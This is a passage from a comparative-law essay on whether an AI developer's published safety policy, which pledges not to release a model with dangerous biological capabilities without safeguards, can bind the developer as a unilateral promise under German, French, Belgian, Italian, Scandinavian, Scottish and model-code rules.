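The lack of payment may also defeat the claim. Under § 518, a contract that promises a gift is valid only if a notary records the promise, although a gift that the donor has already handed over is valid without a notary. No notary records a promise on a web page, so if the sample clause promises a gift, the claim fails even if the user accepted.

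The notary requirement for promised gifts (§ 518) may well not apply. A gift makes the recipient richer at the donor's expense, and under § 517 merely passing up a gain for someone else's benefit is not a gift. A developer that delays a release mainly passes up revenue. Contracts to do something for another person free of charge, known as mandates (§ 662), also do not generally need a notary.

The notary requirement for gift promises still weakens the claimant's case indirectly. A German who promises a named friend €100 as a present is not bound without a notary, even if the friend accepts. A judge aware of that rule will want good evidence before finding that a company took on a much more expensive duty to an unlimited number of strangers by publishing a policy on its website.

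A paying customer can instead argue that the safety policy became part of an existing contract. In his chapter of Baum, Bälz and Dernauer's (2018) *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany*, law professor Patrick Leyens explains that if a supplier agrees to follow a published standard, the standard forms part of what the customer is buying. But the parties must have wanted to include it, and common use in the industry does not prove that they did. Leyens adds that some customers may have chosen the legal minimum to save money.

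The customer would therefore look for a reference to the safety policy in the subscription terms or the sales documents. Even if there is one, the parties might disagree about which version counts. Usually it is the version in force when they made the contract. In a 1998 case, however, a producer had agreed to meet a technical standard when a change to it was already public knowledge, and the Federal Court of Justice held the producer to the new version. A developer could rely on that decision, because the sample clause warns customers that the policy may change. But in the example there was no new version, so the customer could hold the developer to the old one.

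### Can a company bind itself to outsiders?

German scholars have argued for decades about whether the law should bind companies to their public announcements. Most of this work is about codes of conduct on labour standards or corporate governance. Like a safety policy, such a code is a set of rules that a company writes for itself and publishes so that people will trust it.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility*, an article on labour standards, Eva Kocher is sceptical about how much these codes commit a company to. Kocher found that they were mostly unilateral and often very vague. Many did not even set maximum working hours or a minimum age for workers. Companies usually kept control over interpreting and enforcing the rules, and the codes almost never gave rights to the workers they were meant to protect.

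The sample clause is more precise than that, because it names a threshold and lists the filters. It is much the same on control, since the developer runs the tests, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and gives outsiders no procedure for challenging the decision. However, Kocher thinks that codes addressed to consumers are often binding through competition or consumer law, which does not depend on a contract.

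Johannes Köndgen made the most ambitious case for holding companies to their public statements. His 1981 book proposed a form of "self-binding without contract", which Stiller (2013), in *Alternativen zum zweigleisigen Haftungssystem*, explained and compared with rival theories. Köndgen reasoned that people can deal with one another only if they can assume some consistency. When someone presents themselves in a particular way, others form expectations, which grow stronger if the behaviour is repeated. Companies do this deliberately when they use advertising and public relations to convey a definite message. Köndgen thought this came close to a legal promise, which could be made to the public in the market.

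On this theory, advertising is a promise of quality as well as an attempt to sell. A company that enters a market accepts stricter duties than a private person has, because it acts professionally and for profit. A court has to weigh any disclaimer against the impression the rest of the message creates.

Köndgen's theory would suit a claimant who relies on a safety pledge, because developers publish their policies deliberately, refer to them repeatedly and benefit from the trust they create. A clause such as "We may revise this policy" would be one factor to weigh, but not necessarily the decisive one. But the theory's main examples involve buyers who rely on what a seller says about a product, so it would help a customer more than someone who has never dealt with the developer.

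Köndgen's theory is not the law. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, who had developed his own theory of liability for disappointed trust, objected that the law binds people only through contracts they choose to make or by statute. Other critics thought only the legislature could make such a large change. According to Stiller, most reviewers admired Köndgen's sociology and his criticism of existing law, but even sympathetic ones did not find a complete system in the book. Köndgen later recast the idea in terms closer to the traditional division between contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs.

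Leyens takes a position between these two. He accepts that a company can publicly commit itself to future conduct, but if no statute or contract requires that conduct, the commitment lasts only until the company takes it back. His main example is the German Corporate Governance Code. Listed companies do not have to follow its recommendations, but a statute requires them to declare each year whether they do. In two 2009 decisions, the Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders could challenge a resolution approving the management's conduct if the company had failed to correct a false or incomplete declaration. A voluntary standard can therefore have legal consequences, but in these cases a statute imposed the duty to make the declaration, and the people who could complain were the company's own shareholders.

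For other outsiders, Leyens regards a public commitment mainly as evidence of how carefully a company should have behaved. A company that says it follows the strictest standards in its industry invites a court to judge it by those standards. The outsider still needs a legal basis for the claim, such as a tort or a contract that also protects third parties.

Leyens proposes that courts help claimants by making the company explain what it did to comply, because outsiders can rarely see whether a company followed its own procedures. The claimant would still have to prove the breach. Leyens describes the proposal as "nothing more than holding one to the given word". He rejects the objection that it forces defendants to incriminate themselves, because they took on the commitment voluntarily.

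This could matter in a case about an AI model, because the developer has the test results and the records of which filters were ready. If the model later caused harm, an injured person could use the safety policy to argue that the developer had been careless, and the developer would have to explain its decision. The claimant would also have to prove that the missing filters caused the loss, which Leyens expects to be the hardest part of many such cases. The user in Berlin is suing before anyone has been hurt, so she has no loss and, on this approach, no claim for damages.

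## Can a company bind itself by its own declaration in French law?

The consumer association in Paris has an argument that the user in Berlin lacked, because the French Code civil has no equivalent of § 311(1) BGB, the German rule that requires a contract. Since 2016, the Code has also stated that a legal act can be unilateral. French lawyers disagree about whether this lets a company bind itself by declaration alone. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has enforced such declarations only in particular situations.

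### Articles 1100 and 1100-1

The French government rewrote the law of contract by ordinance in February 2016. The part of the code on the sources of obligations now opens with a short list of where obligations come from. In English, the two articles that matter here read roughly as follows:

Under Article 1100 of the French Civil Code, obligations come from legal acts, from legal facts or from legislation alone. They can also come from performing, or promising to perform, a duty of conscience towards someone else. Article 1100-1 defines legal acts as expressions of will that aim to have legal effects. They can be agreements or unilateral, and the rules on contracts govern their validity and effects so far as it makes sense.

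A legal act is something people do to change their legal position, such as signing a lease or making a will. A legal fact is an event that has legal consequences whether or not anyone wanted them, such as a road accident. *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, the translation that the justice ministry commissioned from Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker, translates "duty of conscience" (*devoir de conscience*) as "moral duty".

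The association could rely on either article. Article 1100 requires it to show that a moral duty lies behind the pledge. Article 1100-1 does not, but the association would then have to persuade the judge that a unilateral act can create an obligation at all.

### Does the code recognise unilateral undertakings in general?

The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport au Président de la République relatif à l'ordonnance no 2016-131* (2016), the official report that accompanied the reform, explains that the word "unilateral" in article 1100-1 includes unilateral undertakings. A 2021 law textbook from the publisher Ellipses also treats the article as the source of their recognition.

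The report is not part of the code, and judges do not have to follow it. Sceptics point out that article 1100-1 only defines legal acts, and that many unilateral acts do not create an obligation for their author. A will passes on property, an heir can renounce an inheritance, and a parent can recognise a child. The definition needs the word "unilateral" to cover these acts, so its presence does not prove that a person can take on an obligation by declaration. On this view, French law contains only isolated examples of binding unilateral undertakings, such as the promise to perform a moral duty. A stricter version of this view denies any effect to an undertaking that has no special form and brings its author nothing in return.

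Two features of the reform support the sceptics. The Ministère de la Justice described most of the ordinance as codifying existing case law, and the cases before 2016 concerned particular situations. The code also has separate parts for contracts, for liability outside contract and for other sources of obligations, but none for unilateral undertakings. A judge who enforced one would have to work out how it arises and ends, and who can rely on it.

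The association can fairly answer the second point, because article 1100-1 refers judges to the rules on contracts for this purpose. It could add that a list of the sources of obligations is an odd place for a definition meant mainly for wills and renunciations. The decided cases matter more because the text lets a judge rule either way.

### Promises to honour a moral duty

French lawyers call some duties that lie between morality and law "natural obligations". A court will not order anyone to perform one, but people who have done so voluntarily cannot ask for their money back. Anyone who promises to perform one is bound by the promise. The Ministère de la Justice explained that the second paragraph of article 1100 codifies the case law on these obligations.

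The leading example is a decision of 10 October 1995 by the first civil chamber of the Cour de cassation. A man used to place bets on horse races for his workmates, one of whom had promised him a tenth of the winnings. When the workmate won and refused to pay, the court enforced the promise. It explained that a natural obligation becomes a legal one through a unilateral undertaking to perform it, and that no enforceable debt has to exist beforehand.

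This statement that one person's undertaking can create a debt is about as direct as the association could hope for. But the case involved only a moral duty that the winner owed to one man who had done him a service.

### Advertised prizes

French mail-order companies used to send the kind of prize letter that § 661a covers in Germany. France had no such statute, and for several years its judges could not agree on how to decide these cases.

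Some decisions treated sending the letter as a wrong, which entitled the recipient to damages for disappointment but not necessarily to the prize. Others found a contract, as the second civil chamber did in February 1998 in Mme Fonvieille's suit against the company that had written to her. Judges also tried treating the letter as a unilateral undertaking.

The Cour de cassation settled the matter on 6 September 2002, sitting as a mixed chamber of judges from several of its chambers. A mail-order company had told a man by name, in large letters, that he had won 105,750 francs. The court held that an organiser who announces a prize to a named person, without making clear that it depends on chance, must hand it over. It based this duty on quasi-contract, which covers obligations that arise from voluntary conduct without an agreement, such as the duty to return money received by mistake.

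Each of the other explanations had a drawback. A contract and a unilateral undertaking both require an intention to be bound, and a company that sends out such letters hopes never to pay. Damages for a wrong do not require that intention, but they were usually much less than the prize. Quasi-contract allowed the judges to award the whole prize without pretending the company had meant to give it.

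The decision makes a general theory of unilateral undertakings harder to support, because the court had a suitable case and chose a different basis for its ruling. The rule it adopted fits the sample clause no better than § 661a does.

### Employers' undertakings

French courts have used the unilateral undertaking most freely in labour law. For example, an employer might announce an annual bonus in a memo without putting it in a contract or negotiating it with a union. Desbarats and Jazottes (2012) explain in *La responsabilité sociale des entreprises* that the Cour de cassation recognised unilateral undertakings to give legal force to commitments that create legitimate expectations among staff but do not come from a traditional source of labour law. Among other conditions, the undertaking must give employees an advantage or a guarantee.

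An employer can withdraw the undertaking without the employees' consent, but it must inform the staff representatives and each employee concerned, and give enough notice for negotiations to take place. If it skips one of these steps, employees can keep claiming the benefit.

The French rule on employers' undertakings helps the association deal with the developer's right to revise its policy. Employers may also end their undertakings, but they remain bound until they do so properly. A developer that releases its model in breach of its policy, without first revising the policy, looks rather like an employer that stops paying a promised bonus without ending the undertaking.

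But an employer makes its promise to a definite group of people who already have contracts with it. A safety policy that promised to protect staff who report a breach would fit this model well, but the sample clause gives the developer's employees no more than it gives everyone else.

### Rewards as offers to the public

The French code has no equivalent of § 657. French lawyers have traditionally explained a promise of reward as a contract, in which the advertisement is an offer to the public and the person who returns the lost object accepts it. Article 1114 allows an offer to the public if it contains the essential elements of the contract and shows a will to be bound if someone accepts.

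On this explanation, a researcher who reports a software flaw without having heard of the developer's bug bounty has accepted nothing and cannot claim the €20,000, though they could under § 657. If French law recognises unilateral undertakings in general, the researcher could claim it in France too, so the dispute over article 1100-1 can matter in practice even for ordinary rewards.

French law may protect researchers slightly more than German law if they know about the bounty when the developer withdraws it. Under article 1116, an offer must stay open for the period stated in it or, if there is none, for a reasonable time. A developer that withdraws the bounty too early still prevents a contract, but it has to compensate the researcher for losses other than the missed reward. In Germany, the researcher gets no compensation after a proper withdrawal.

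The sample clause makes a poor offer in France for the same reasons as in England and Germany.

### The "exclusively moral" undertaking of 2007

None of these cases involved a company that had expressly said its promise was not legally binding. A dispute over jumpers and T-shirts raised the question of whether such a promise could still bind the company.

Créations Nelson, which sold clothes under the Comptoir des cotonniers brand, had accused two companies in the Camaïeu group of copying its designs. The three companies signed a settlement on 19 November 2001, in which Camaïeu International undertook not to copy the products Nelson sold. The settlement described this undertaking as "exclusively moral" and stated that a breach would not count as a failure to perform the agreement.

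A few weeks later the companies were in dispute again. In January 2005 the Paris Court of Appeal found that one Camaïeu garment infringed Nelson's rights in a design called Drap. The court found that another Nelson design, Danloux, was not new or original enough for legal protection, but it still held the Camaïeu companies liable for selling a garment that reproduced it, because of the undertaking not to copy. It also objected that they had tried to make their copies look like a range.

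The Camaïeu companies appealed, arguing that a court cannot enforce a purely moral undertaking and that the judges had distorted a clear contract. The Cour de cassation's commercial chamber dismissed the appeal in *Chambre commerciale 23 janvier 2007 n° 05-13.189* (2007). It held that Camaïeu International, by promising not to copy, "even if morally", had expressed an unequivocal and deliberate will to bind itself to its competitor, and that the clause was therefore legally binding.

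The undertaking made a difference to the result because design law did not protect Danloux. A claimant relying on a safety pledge is in a similar position when no statute forbids the release.

The law professors Mestre and Fages (2007), in *L'article 1134 du code civil et la pesée juridique des mots*, took the decision as a sign that French judges want to decide for themselves where legal obligation begins, rather than leave this to the parties. They thought the decision went particularly far because Camaïeu had deliberately called its undertaking moral, and they suspected that the context explained the outcome. That seems right, since a company that has just been in a dispute over copying and promises its opponent that it will stop is unlikely to be expressing a mere hope.

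The judges found that Camaïeu intended to be bound, despite the label it had chosen, so a claimant who relies on the ruling still has to prove such an intention. In its *Rapport sur la responsabilité des sociétés et de leurs dirigeants* (2020), the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, a committee that studies legal questions for the Paris financial centre, read the ruling more broadly, as meaning that a moral undertaking can bind even without that intention if it is precise enough.

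More importantly, the case concerned a contract. Camaïeu made its promise to a named competitor, Nelson, in a settlement that Nelson signed. Because Nelson had accepted the promise, the judges did not need to decide whether a promise can bind without acceptance.

### What this means for a "morally binding" accord

After the 2007 decision, a French judge would not dismiss a claim based on the White House accord merely because President Trump called it "morally binding". The AI companies are in a weaker position than Camaïeu on this point, because Camaïeu wrote its reservation into the agreement, whereas Trump's description was a remark to reporters.

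Camaïeu had made a promise to Nelson, but the companies that signed the accord made none to a French consumer association. Their promises are most naturally read as made to one another, or perhaps to the American government. The association can use the 2007 decision to answer the argument that the companies took on only a moral duty, but not the argument that they owed this duty to somebody else.

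French judges would also look at how firmly each part of the accord was worded. On 20 February 2007, the same chamber considered shareholders' promise to see to it that a company's cash needs were met "as well as possible" for a year. The Paris Court of Appeal had read this as a promise of reasonable efforts, but the Cour de cassation held that the shareholders had promised the result. Mestre and Fages contrast this promise with promises to do what one can, which require only effort. The companies' statement that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January is closer to a promise of effort.

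### Company codes of conduct as undertakings

French scholars have been more willing than their German colleagues to treat a company's code of conduct as a binding declaration. Desbarats and Jazottes consider the unilateral undertaking a possible basis for enforcing such a code. They quote the view that this solution is attractive at a time when the public expects companies to contribute to the common good.

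According to the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, François Guy Trébulle argued in 2003 that a company that makes a sufficiently precise declaration in an ethics charter recognises an obligation, even if it adds that the declaration is not a legal commitment. The committee agreed that precision might mark the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable commitments. It added that judges could take into account the profit that companies make from such promises. But it warned that its list of possible legal grounds, including the unilateral undertaking, described how the law might develop, not the law as it stood.

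The committee cites two decisions that reach different conclusions. In the first, a French association and the Palestine Liberation Organization sued companies in the Alstom and Veolia groups that had helped build the Jerusalem tramway. One question was whether the companies owed the plaintiffs anything under the companies' ethics codes and the UN Global Compact, a set of principles that companies can sign. In March 2013 the Versailles Court of Appeal held that these documents expressed values, contained only recommendations and rules of conduct, and created no obligations that outsiders could enforce.

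A lower court in Lyon was more receptive in February 2015. The company AFFCOM displayed a quality label on its website that was supposed to guarantee a service in line with the regulations. The court found that AFFCOM had broken its "voluntary, unilateral and public" undertaking to follow the rules on advertising and roadside signs. This is close to what the association needs, because the court held a company to a promise published on its website.

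The Lyon decision is a weak precedent, however. AFFCOM had promised only to obey rules that already applied to it, while the sample clause goes beyond what the law may require. The court also relied on the old article on quasi-contracts, as the mixed chamber had done for prizes. The reformed code regulates three quasi-contracts, and the committee thought the wording of article 1300 allowed judges to create others. One member of its working group formally objected to using this as a basis for lawsuits over company commitments.

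In *Codes de conduite*, Larouer (2024) concluded that codes companies adopt voluntarily have no independent legal force. Judges can fit a code's contents into existing legal categories, such as the unilateral undertaking, but Larouer finds that scholars do this more often than courts. The clearest exceptions are codes that become part of a company's internal staff rules or its contracts. In three decisions between 2019 and 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held that suppliers' serious breaches of ethical commitments justified ending the business relationship abruptly. The court applied those codes against suppliers that had agreed to them, not against the companies that had written them.

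One of Larouer's reasons is that a private company lacks the legitimacy to make law. This is a good objection when a company wants to impose its code on others, but much less convincing when others want to hold the company to its own code, since they are asking the judge to enforce a promise, not to treat the company as a legislator.

A paying customer could instead argue that the safety policy is part of the contract. French courts tend to treat brochures and catalogues as contractual, and Desbarats and Jazottes see no reason to treat an ethics charter differently. Under article 1127-1, a business that makes an offer online must tell customers how to consult any professional or commercial rules by which it intends to be bound. If a developer listed its safety policy among these rules, a French subscriber would have good evidence that the contract included it. The association could not use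 this argument for itself because it has no subscription.

Judges have sometimes treated a company's breach of its own rules as a fault, as in the *Erika* oil spill case. A claimant who argues fault this way does not need to prove that the company made a binding promise.

### The sample clause before a French judge

The association's best argument begins with article 1100, because even the sceptics accept that a promise to perform a moral duty can bind without acceptance. The law professor Muriel Fabre-Magnan has developed this idea for companies, and the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris adopted it as one of its possible grounds. A company that has violated human rights or seriously damaged the environment has a duty of conscience. If it then makes even a soft commitment about that conduct, a court could enforce the commitment as a promise to perform that duty.

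The association could adapt the argument as follows:

1. A developer whose own tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has a moral duty to the potential victims not to release it without safeguards.
2. The sample clause is a promise to perform that duty. It names the threshold and refers to listed filters and controls, so it is much more precise than the values in the Versailles case.
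3. Under article 1100, the promise creates an obligation without anyone's acceptance.

A developer that uses the usual defence, that its pledge is only morally binding, admits the moral duty that article 1100 requires. It would then have to argue that it recognised the duty but did not promise to perform it, which is difficult after writing "We will not release".

If the judge does not accept that such a moral duty existed, the association can rely on article 1100-1 instead. It would cite the official report to show that the reform recognised unilateral undertakings, and the 2007 decision to show that judges look past the label a company chooses.

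The developer might first reply that it kept the right to revise the policy. Article 1304-2 of the code makes an obligation void if it depends on a condition that the debtor alone controls, and the developer would argue that a promise lasting only as long as it likes is void for the same reason. The association can answer with the rule that an employer is bound by its commitment until it withdraws it, since this developer never withdrew its policy.

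A more serious reply is that article 1100 refers to a duty "towards someone else", and it is unclear who that would be in the developer's case. In the 1995 case it was the workmate who had placed the bets. The companies in Fabre-Magnan's example had already harmed people or the environment. The developer in Paris has not yet harmed anyone, and the potential victims of a biological weapon include almost everybody. If its general moral duty not to endanger others became a legal obligation as soon as it published a policy, millions of people would have the same claim.

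The association could answer that the code does not require the other person to be named. An offer of a reward is also addressed to strangers. But a stranger who claims a reward has set himself apart from other readers by doing what the advertisement asked, and the sample clause gives its readers no way to set themselves apart.

The developer would probably win on this point. The association's case is still stronger in France than in Germany, because a French judge could accept it without contradicting the text of the code or finding a gap in it. But the judge would have to go beyond the Cour de cassation decisions described here, in which the beneficiary was a workmate, the named recipient of a letter, an employee or a business rival. The association would have a stronger claim if the developer had stated in the policy to whom it owed the promise, for instance its subscribers or a public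 body that tests AI models.

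## Do other European systems go further?

Several do. Some systems have a general rule that a serious public promise binds its maker without acceptance, while others make such promises binding only in cases the law lists, or not at all. Germany has a short list of such cases, and French lawyers still disagree about whether France has a general rule. Belgium has put a general rule in its civil code, and Scotland and some Scandinavian countries have long recognised one.

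### Belgium's new civil code

Belgium inherited the French Code civil and has been replacing it book by book. A law of 28 April 2022 introduced Book 5, on obligations (George, *L'adoption du Livre 5 du Code civil*, 2023). Book 5 took effect on 1 January 2023 and covers only legal acts made from then on, including unilateral ones (Loyens & Loeff, *Real Estate Update*, 2022). The first AI developer to pilot a safety policy did so in September 2023, so the new rules apply to all such policies.

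Article 5.125 defines a unilateral legal act much as the French code does. It adds a sentence that the French code lacks, under which a person can use such an act to "bind himself by his will alone in favour of another" (English translation). Under article 5.126, each type of unilateral act follows its own rules, and the rules on contracts fill the gaps.

The second sentence of article 5.125 answers the French sceptics' main objection. It deals expressly with taking on an obligation, so a Belgian lawyer cannot dismiss it as a reference to wills and renunciations.

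Before the bill, Belgium's Court of Cassation had recognised the unilateral undertaking as a source of obligations in its own right. The drafters cited its decisions of 1980, 1981 and 2002 in the commentary on the bill, published by De Kamer, the lower house of the Belgian parliament. They also wrote that the normal remedy is performance, meaning that a court orders the promisor to do what it promised.

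In the 1980 decision, a building contractor lost a claim based on circular letters in which the minister of public works had supposedly made a commitment. The minister had sent the letters to heads of department in the ministry, not to contractors, and the courts found no intention to be bound towards the claimant.

Claimants did better in February 2018, when the Brussels Court of Appeal applied the doctrine in favour of victims of Softenon, a brand of thalidomide, who had sued the Belgian state (de Saint Moulin, *L'engagement unilatéral de volonté à la rescousse des victimes du Softenon*). The court required the state to perform its undertaking because performance was possible and the victims were not abusing their rights by demanding it. In one respect, a promise is easier to enforce against a government than against a company, because people expect a government to act for the public. Still,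 the case shows that Belgian judges will enforce such an undertaking when a lot is at stake.

### A company code under Belgian law

In a master's thesis at UCLouvain, *La force obligatoire des codes de conduite*, Denoncin (2025) asked when a Belgian court could treat a company's code of conduct as a unilateral undertaking. A safety policy is the same kind of document, so most of the analysis also applies to the sample clause.

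The company must first have communicated its commitment. Publication is enough for a commitment addressed to an unlimited number of people, and a company that posts its own code on its website has clearly met this condition. The condition is harder to apply to codes that several companies sign together. Meta signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation, but Denoncin knew of no announcement by Meta itself and argued that a signatory that stays silent has not bound itself to the public. A claimant who relies on the Seoul commitments should therefore look for a statement by the company, not only a government's list of signatories.

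A unilateral undertaking is also a subsidiary source of obligations in Belgium, meaning that it cannot create a duty the promisor already has for another reason. A Lyon court held the French company AFFCOM to its promise to follow existing advertising rules. In Belgium, that promise would have added nothing to the company's duties. The sample clause would add a duty, at least where no statute already forbids the release.

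The developer's strongest defence would be that it never meant to take on a legal duty. Belgian scholars disagree about who has to prove this. Some follow Pothier, who thought that a promise was legally binding unless the promisor or the circumstances indicated otherwise. Others, including Sophie Stijns, reply that people are free not to bind themselves, so nobody should presume that they have. The Brussels Court of Appeal took the second view in 1984. The dispute matters only if the evidence leaves the judge in doubt, which could easily happen with a safety policy.

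Two other features of Belgian law help the developer. If a promise is unclear, the judge interprets it in favour of the person who made it. According to Jafferali (2026), in *Interpretation and Characterisation of Contracts in the New Belgian Civil Code*, Belgium has also kept a subjective approach, in which the judge looks for what the parties really intended. A developer could try to use internal emails to show that it regarded the policy as a statement of principles, but it could not rely on a secret reservation, because Belgian law ignores those. In Denoncin's view, the judge should treat the company as bound if the claimant could legitimately believe that it meant to be.

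The remaining question is to whom the developer owes the duty, which was also the weakest point of the French claim. Denoncin distinguishes the people a code protects from the people it addresses, and considers only the second group to be promisees. The sample clause plainly protects the potential victims of a biological weapon, but it is less clear whether the developer was addressing them or only its customers, investors and regulators. Denoncin expects a claim to be harder the more distant the claimant is from the company, which would favour a subscriber over a member of the public.

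Denoncin concludes that a code can create obligations in this way, but that it will be hard to prove what the company undertook, and to whom. The same seems true of the sample clause. The important difference from Germany is that the claimant would be arguing about what the developer meant, and would not lose simply because nobody had accepted the promise.

### Italy, Austria and the Netherlands

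Italy, like Germany, has a closed list of binding unilateral promises, but states the rule more explicitly. Under article 1987 of its civil code, a unilateral promise of a performance creates an obligation only in the cases that the law allows. One of these is the promise to the public in article 1989, which binds as soon as the promisor makes it public.

Italy's Article 1989 is broader than Germany's § 657 BGB in a way that could matter for safety pledges. Both cover promises to people who perform a particular act, but Article 1989 also covers promises to people in a particular situation. An Italian company that promises €500 to every family whose home floods this winter is bound, even though the families do not have to do anything.

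The sample clause still fails because it does not describe a situation that entitles anyone to anything. But different wording would help more in Italy than in Germany. If the developer promised every hospital using its models that it would keep the listed filters in place, a hospital in Milan could argue that it was in the situation described and that the filters were a performance for its benefit. A German court would still ask what act the hospital had performed and what reward the developer had promised for it.

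The Italian rule has a time limit that would help a developer. If the promise has no deadline, and its nature or purpose does not imply one, it stops binding the promisor after a year unless someone has told the promisor that the situation has arisen or that they have performed the act. Before then, the promisor can revoke it only for good reason. A developer would therefore have less freedom to change its policy in the first year than under § 658 BGB, but might owe nothing afterwards.

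Austrian law is close to German law on this point. Austria's civil code of 1811 describes a contract as a promise that the other side accepts. Its § 860 makes an exception for rewards, with much the same rules as the BGB on knowledge of the promise and on withdrawal. The sample clause falls outside that exception too.

When the Netherlands reformed its civil code in the 1990s, it considered but rejected a broader rule under which a promise would bind without acceptance, according to *Promise, Unilateral*. Rewards are again an exception in practice. Dutch law is more relaxed than German law about gifts. A promise of a gift does not generally need a notary, and the law can treat someone who learns of the offer and does not refuse it as having accepted. That rule works for an offer to a particular person, but a safety policy on a public website is not addressed to anyone who could be expected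 to refuse it.

### The Scandinavian promise

Scandinavian lawyers treat a promise (*løfte*) as binding on its own and a contract as a combination of promises. Under this theory, a person who promises a gift or a reward is bound whether or not anyone accepts. In a sale, the seller's promise to deliver is conditional on the buyer's promise to pay, and the two together make the contract. A German lawyer would explain the sale as a meeting of wills.

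The theory fits the sample clause well in one respect. The developer asks for nothing in return, so its promise does not depend on a promise from the reader. The user in Berlin would not have to argue that opening an account was an acceptance.

But *Promise, Unilateral* illustrates the theory with gifts and rewards, where the beneficiary is obvious. A promise that protects everyone equally is less like those examples. The encyclopedia also describes only "some" Scandinavian systems as recognizing unilateral promises in general, so a claimant could not assume that judges in EU members Denmark, Sweden and Finland would agree.

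### Scotland

Scotland's law of promises is one of the most generous in Europe. Its legal system is mixed, combining civil-law ideas with English common law. Scotland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom, so its courts no longer apply EU law as a member state's would.

The seventeenth-century jurist James Dalrymple, Viscount Stair, distinguished an offer, which depends on acceptance, from a *pollicitatio*, which depends on someone performing an act, and from a promise, which depends on neither. Stair's *pollicitatio* was broader than the Roman promise to a town and would include a bug bounty. The sample clause is closest to a promise because, although it is conditional on the model's test results and the state of the filters, it does not require a reader to accept or do anything.

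Scots lawyers still treat such a promise as a separate kind of obligation from a contract, as Martin Hogg, a legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, explains in *Promise and Donation in Louisiana and Comparative Law* (2011). He defines a promise as a commitment to do something beneficial for another person or to refrain from doing something. The developer's promise to hold back a model fits the second half of this definition.

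The main formal obstacle is the Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995, which normally requires a promise made for nothing in return to be in a signed document. The Act exempts promises made in the course of business, and a developer would struggle to argue that a policy about when it will release its products falls outside that exception. An unsigned web page should therefore satisfy the Act.

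Scottish judges have been more cautious than these rules suggest. They have traditionally interpreted promises strictly, as Hogg noted in *Promise* (2010), and would not usually infer one promise from the express words of another. A judge might hold the developer to the exact filters on its list, but would be unlikely to find an additional promise to keep the public safe.

*Unilateral Promises*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, also describes the Scottish courts' general approach as restrictive, though they have occasionally enforced promises in commercial cases. It argues that the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Carlyle* is hard to reconcile with this approach. The court held the bank to its assurance that it would fund a property developer's building project. The assurance was informal, but the bank had given it to one customer who was about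 to commit a great deal of money, whereas the readers of a safety policy have had no such conversation with the AI developer.

### Two model codes

Groups of European academics have also drafted model rules for contract law, partly in the hope that legislators would use them. Two sets recognise binding promises in general terms. Under article 2:107 of the Principles of European Contract Law (PECL), a promise binds without acceptance if the promisor intends it to. Article II.-1:103(2) of the later Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) makes a valid unilateral undertaking binding "if it is intended to be legally binding without acceptance".

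Neither is law. No parliament has enacted them, and a claimant cannot base a lawsuit on them alone. At most, a judge who has to fill a gap in national law might cite them as evidence that the rule is workable.

The sample clause would do reasonably well under the DCFR. A promise normally takes effect only when notice of it reaches the promisee, but public declarations are an exception, so the developer would not need to know who had read its policy. The claimant would still have to show the required intention from the developer's words and the circumstances of their publication.

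Because both codes drop the requirement of acceptance, whether a promise binds depends almost entirely on intention. This is sensible when a bank guarantees a payment in writing, since few people would doubt what it meant. It suits a safety policy less well, because the policy may mix firm commitments with plans and advertising. The UNIDROIT Principles, a third set of model rules, cover international commercial contracts and follow the more traditional rule that a contract is required.

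### Should promise be a separate obligation?

Hogg calls promise the "neglected obligation" of European private law. In his account, contract probably began to replace promise as the central idea with the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Lawyers have since had to explain many one-sided commitments as if they were agreements between two parties.

In the English case *Harvela Investments v Royal Trust Company of Canada* (1986), for example, a seller invited sealed bids for shares and promised to accept the highest valid one. The House of Lords enforced that promise as a unilateral contract. Hogg thinks it looks more like a promise that bound the seller from the start, without anyone's acceptance. If courts already enforce such commitments, they could be more open about the reason.

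Hogg's argument is also strong on gifts. Many systems treat a gift as a contract, partly to stop people from giving away property without thinking and partly to protect recipients from unwanted gifts. Hogg replies that the recipient can have a right to refuse, and that the law can guard against hasty gifts without making the obligation depend on the recipient's agreement. The right to refuse also answers the objection, raised earlier by defenders of the German rule, that nobody should have a right forced on them.

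The sample clause is one of the unusual cases in which recognising a separate kind of promise would make a practical difference. Société de législation comparée, a French comparative law society, argued that such recognition would seldom change a result, because courts can usually find an implied acceptance. This may well be true of gifts and business guarantees, but most of the people a safety policy protects have never read it, so a court could not easily find that they had accepted it.

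Others might worry that companies will promise less if courts enforce what they say. Denoncin discusses a related argument by Mark Kawakami, who fears that legal enforcement can weaken a company's own ethical reasons for keeping its word. The standard illustration is an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price and no longer felt a duty to be on time.

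Denoncin doubts that this settles the matter. The research on whether legal rules crowd out good motives is mixed. Many companies also publish codes mainly to attract customers or discourage regulation, so they may have little ethical motivation to lose. Some companies that faced lawsuits over their codes expanded them, while others deleted the provisions that had led to the lawsuits.

If a developer deleted its sample clause, the public would know less about its plans and have one less standard to judge it by. Denoncin sees an advantage even in this, because people would stop relying on a promise the company had not taken seriously. That is some comfort to investors, who can put their money elsewhere, but the potential victims of a dangerous model have no similar choice.

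Supporters of unilateral promises also disagree about what counts as evidence of one. *Unilateral Promises* argues, against a suggestion by Hogg, that the recipient's later conduct can help show whether a statement was a binding promise. For example, if hospitals bought a developer's models after asking about its safety policy, a court might more readily see the policy as a commitment. On this approach, a claimant could still use conduct that would once have served as acceptance, but she would not need it to win.

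### The sample clause in each system

The table assumes that the country's own law governs the claim, which is a separate question for a developer based in California.

| System | Does a serious public promise bind without acceptance? | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Only in listed cases | Fails, because it offers no reward for an act |
| Austria | Only in listed cases | Fails for the same reason |
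| Italy | Only in listed cases | Fails, but a promise to people in a defined situation might succeed |
| Netherlands | In practice, only for rewards | Fails without an acceptance |
| France | Disputed | Arguable, but probably fails because the promisee is too uncertain |
| Scandinavian countries | Yes, in at least some of them | Possible, if the developer meant to bind itself to the claimant |
| Scotland | Yes | Possible, but judges read promises strictly |
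| Belgium | Yes, under article 5.125 | Possible, if the claimant proves intention and was someone the policy addressed |

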